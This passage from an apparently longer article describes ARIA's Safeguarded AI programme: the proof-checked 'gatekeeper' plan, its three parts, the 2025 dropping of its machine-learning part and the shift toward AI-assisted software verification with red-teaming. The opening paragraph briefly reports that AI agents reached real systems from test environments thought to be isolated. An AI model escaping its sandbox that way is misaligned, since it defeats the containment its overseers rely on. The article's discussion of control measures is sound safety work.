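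Dalrymple and colleagues' most general defense is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and outsiders can then challenge the assumptions, but the assumptions may still be wrong. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026. That year, agents reached real systems from tests thought to be isolated, which is evidence that even developers' models of their own test environments can be incomplete.

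### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, its first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper". Some AI models would help experts write world models and specifications, and people would audit every change. Other AI models would search for proofs, and a further training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. The resulting system could be used only if a verified checker accepted the proof.

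The programme had three parts, each meant to refute a common doubt:

| Part | Doubt it was meant to refute |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world |
| Machine learning: a controller with proven safety limits that outperforms uncertified ones | Such systems could not compete economically |
| Applications: use in areas such as power grids or clinical trials | Nobody would adopt them |

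Dalrymple also had the political aim of convincing scientists worldwide that superhuman AI, used only inside such safeguards, could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in less than 15 years. In his simplified game-theoretic model, companies and states could have reason to agree to this path if the safeguarded AI also delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

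In November 2025, ARIA announced it was dropping the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18m. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the skills ARIA had planned to pay for. ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant for the main funding phase, so it stopped the selection.

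ARIA then canceled the second phase of applications in physical systems such as power grids, but let existing projects finish. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer alternative to general access through a chat window. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director.

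In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18m to the toolkit for writing and checking proofs. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and so aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also expects AI agents to produce more proofs than people can review, so people will mainly have to check specifications and assumptions. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

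These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, and they don't show that world models for power grids are impossible. But the programme will no longer fund the experiment most likely to settle that question, an attempt to build a learned controller that has proven safety limits and outperforms uncertified ones.

Software security needs a much smaller world model. For a firewall, it consists mainly of the semantics of the programming language, a description of the hardware and a list of what an attacker may do. The attacker's actions are demonic choices, and the specification can often be precise.

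In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA offered £20m to teams that would use AI to verify critical software in eight-week sprints. It has since awarded a total of £22m to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call, with £2.5m to £3.5m for each team and a deadline of 31 October 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding rules require teams to state their assumptions about attackers, and a separate red team then attacks each verified system. These attacks can reveal false assumptions about hardware, users or attackers that the proof checker could not detect.
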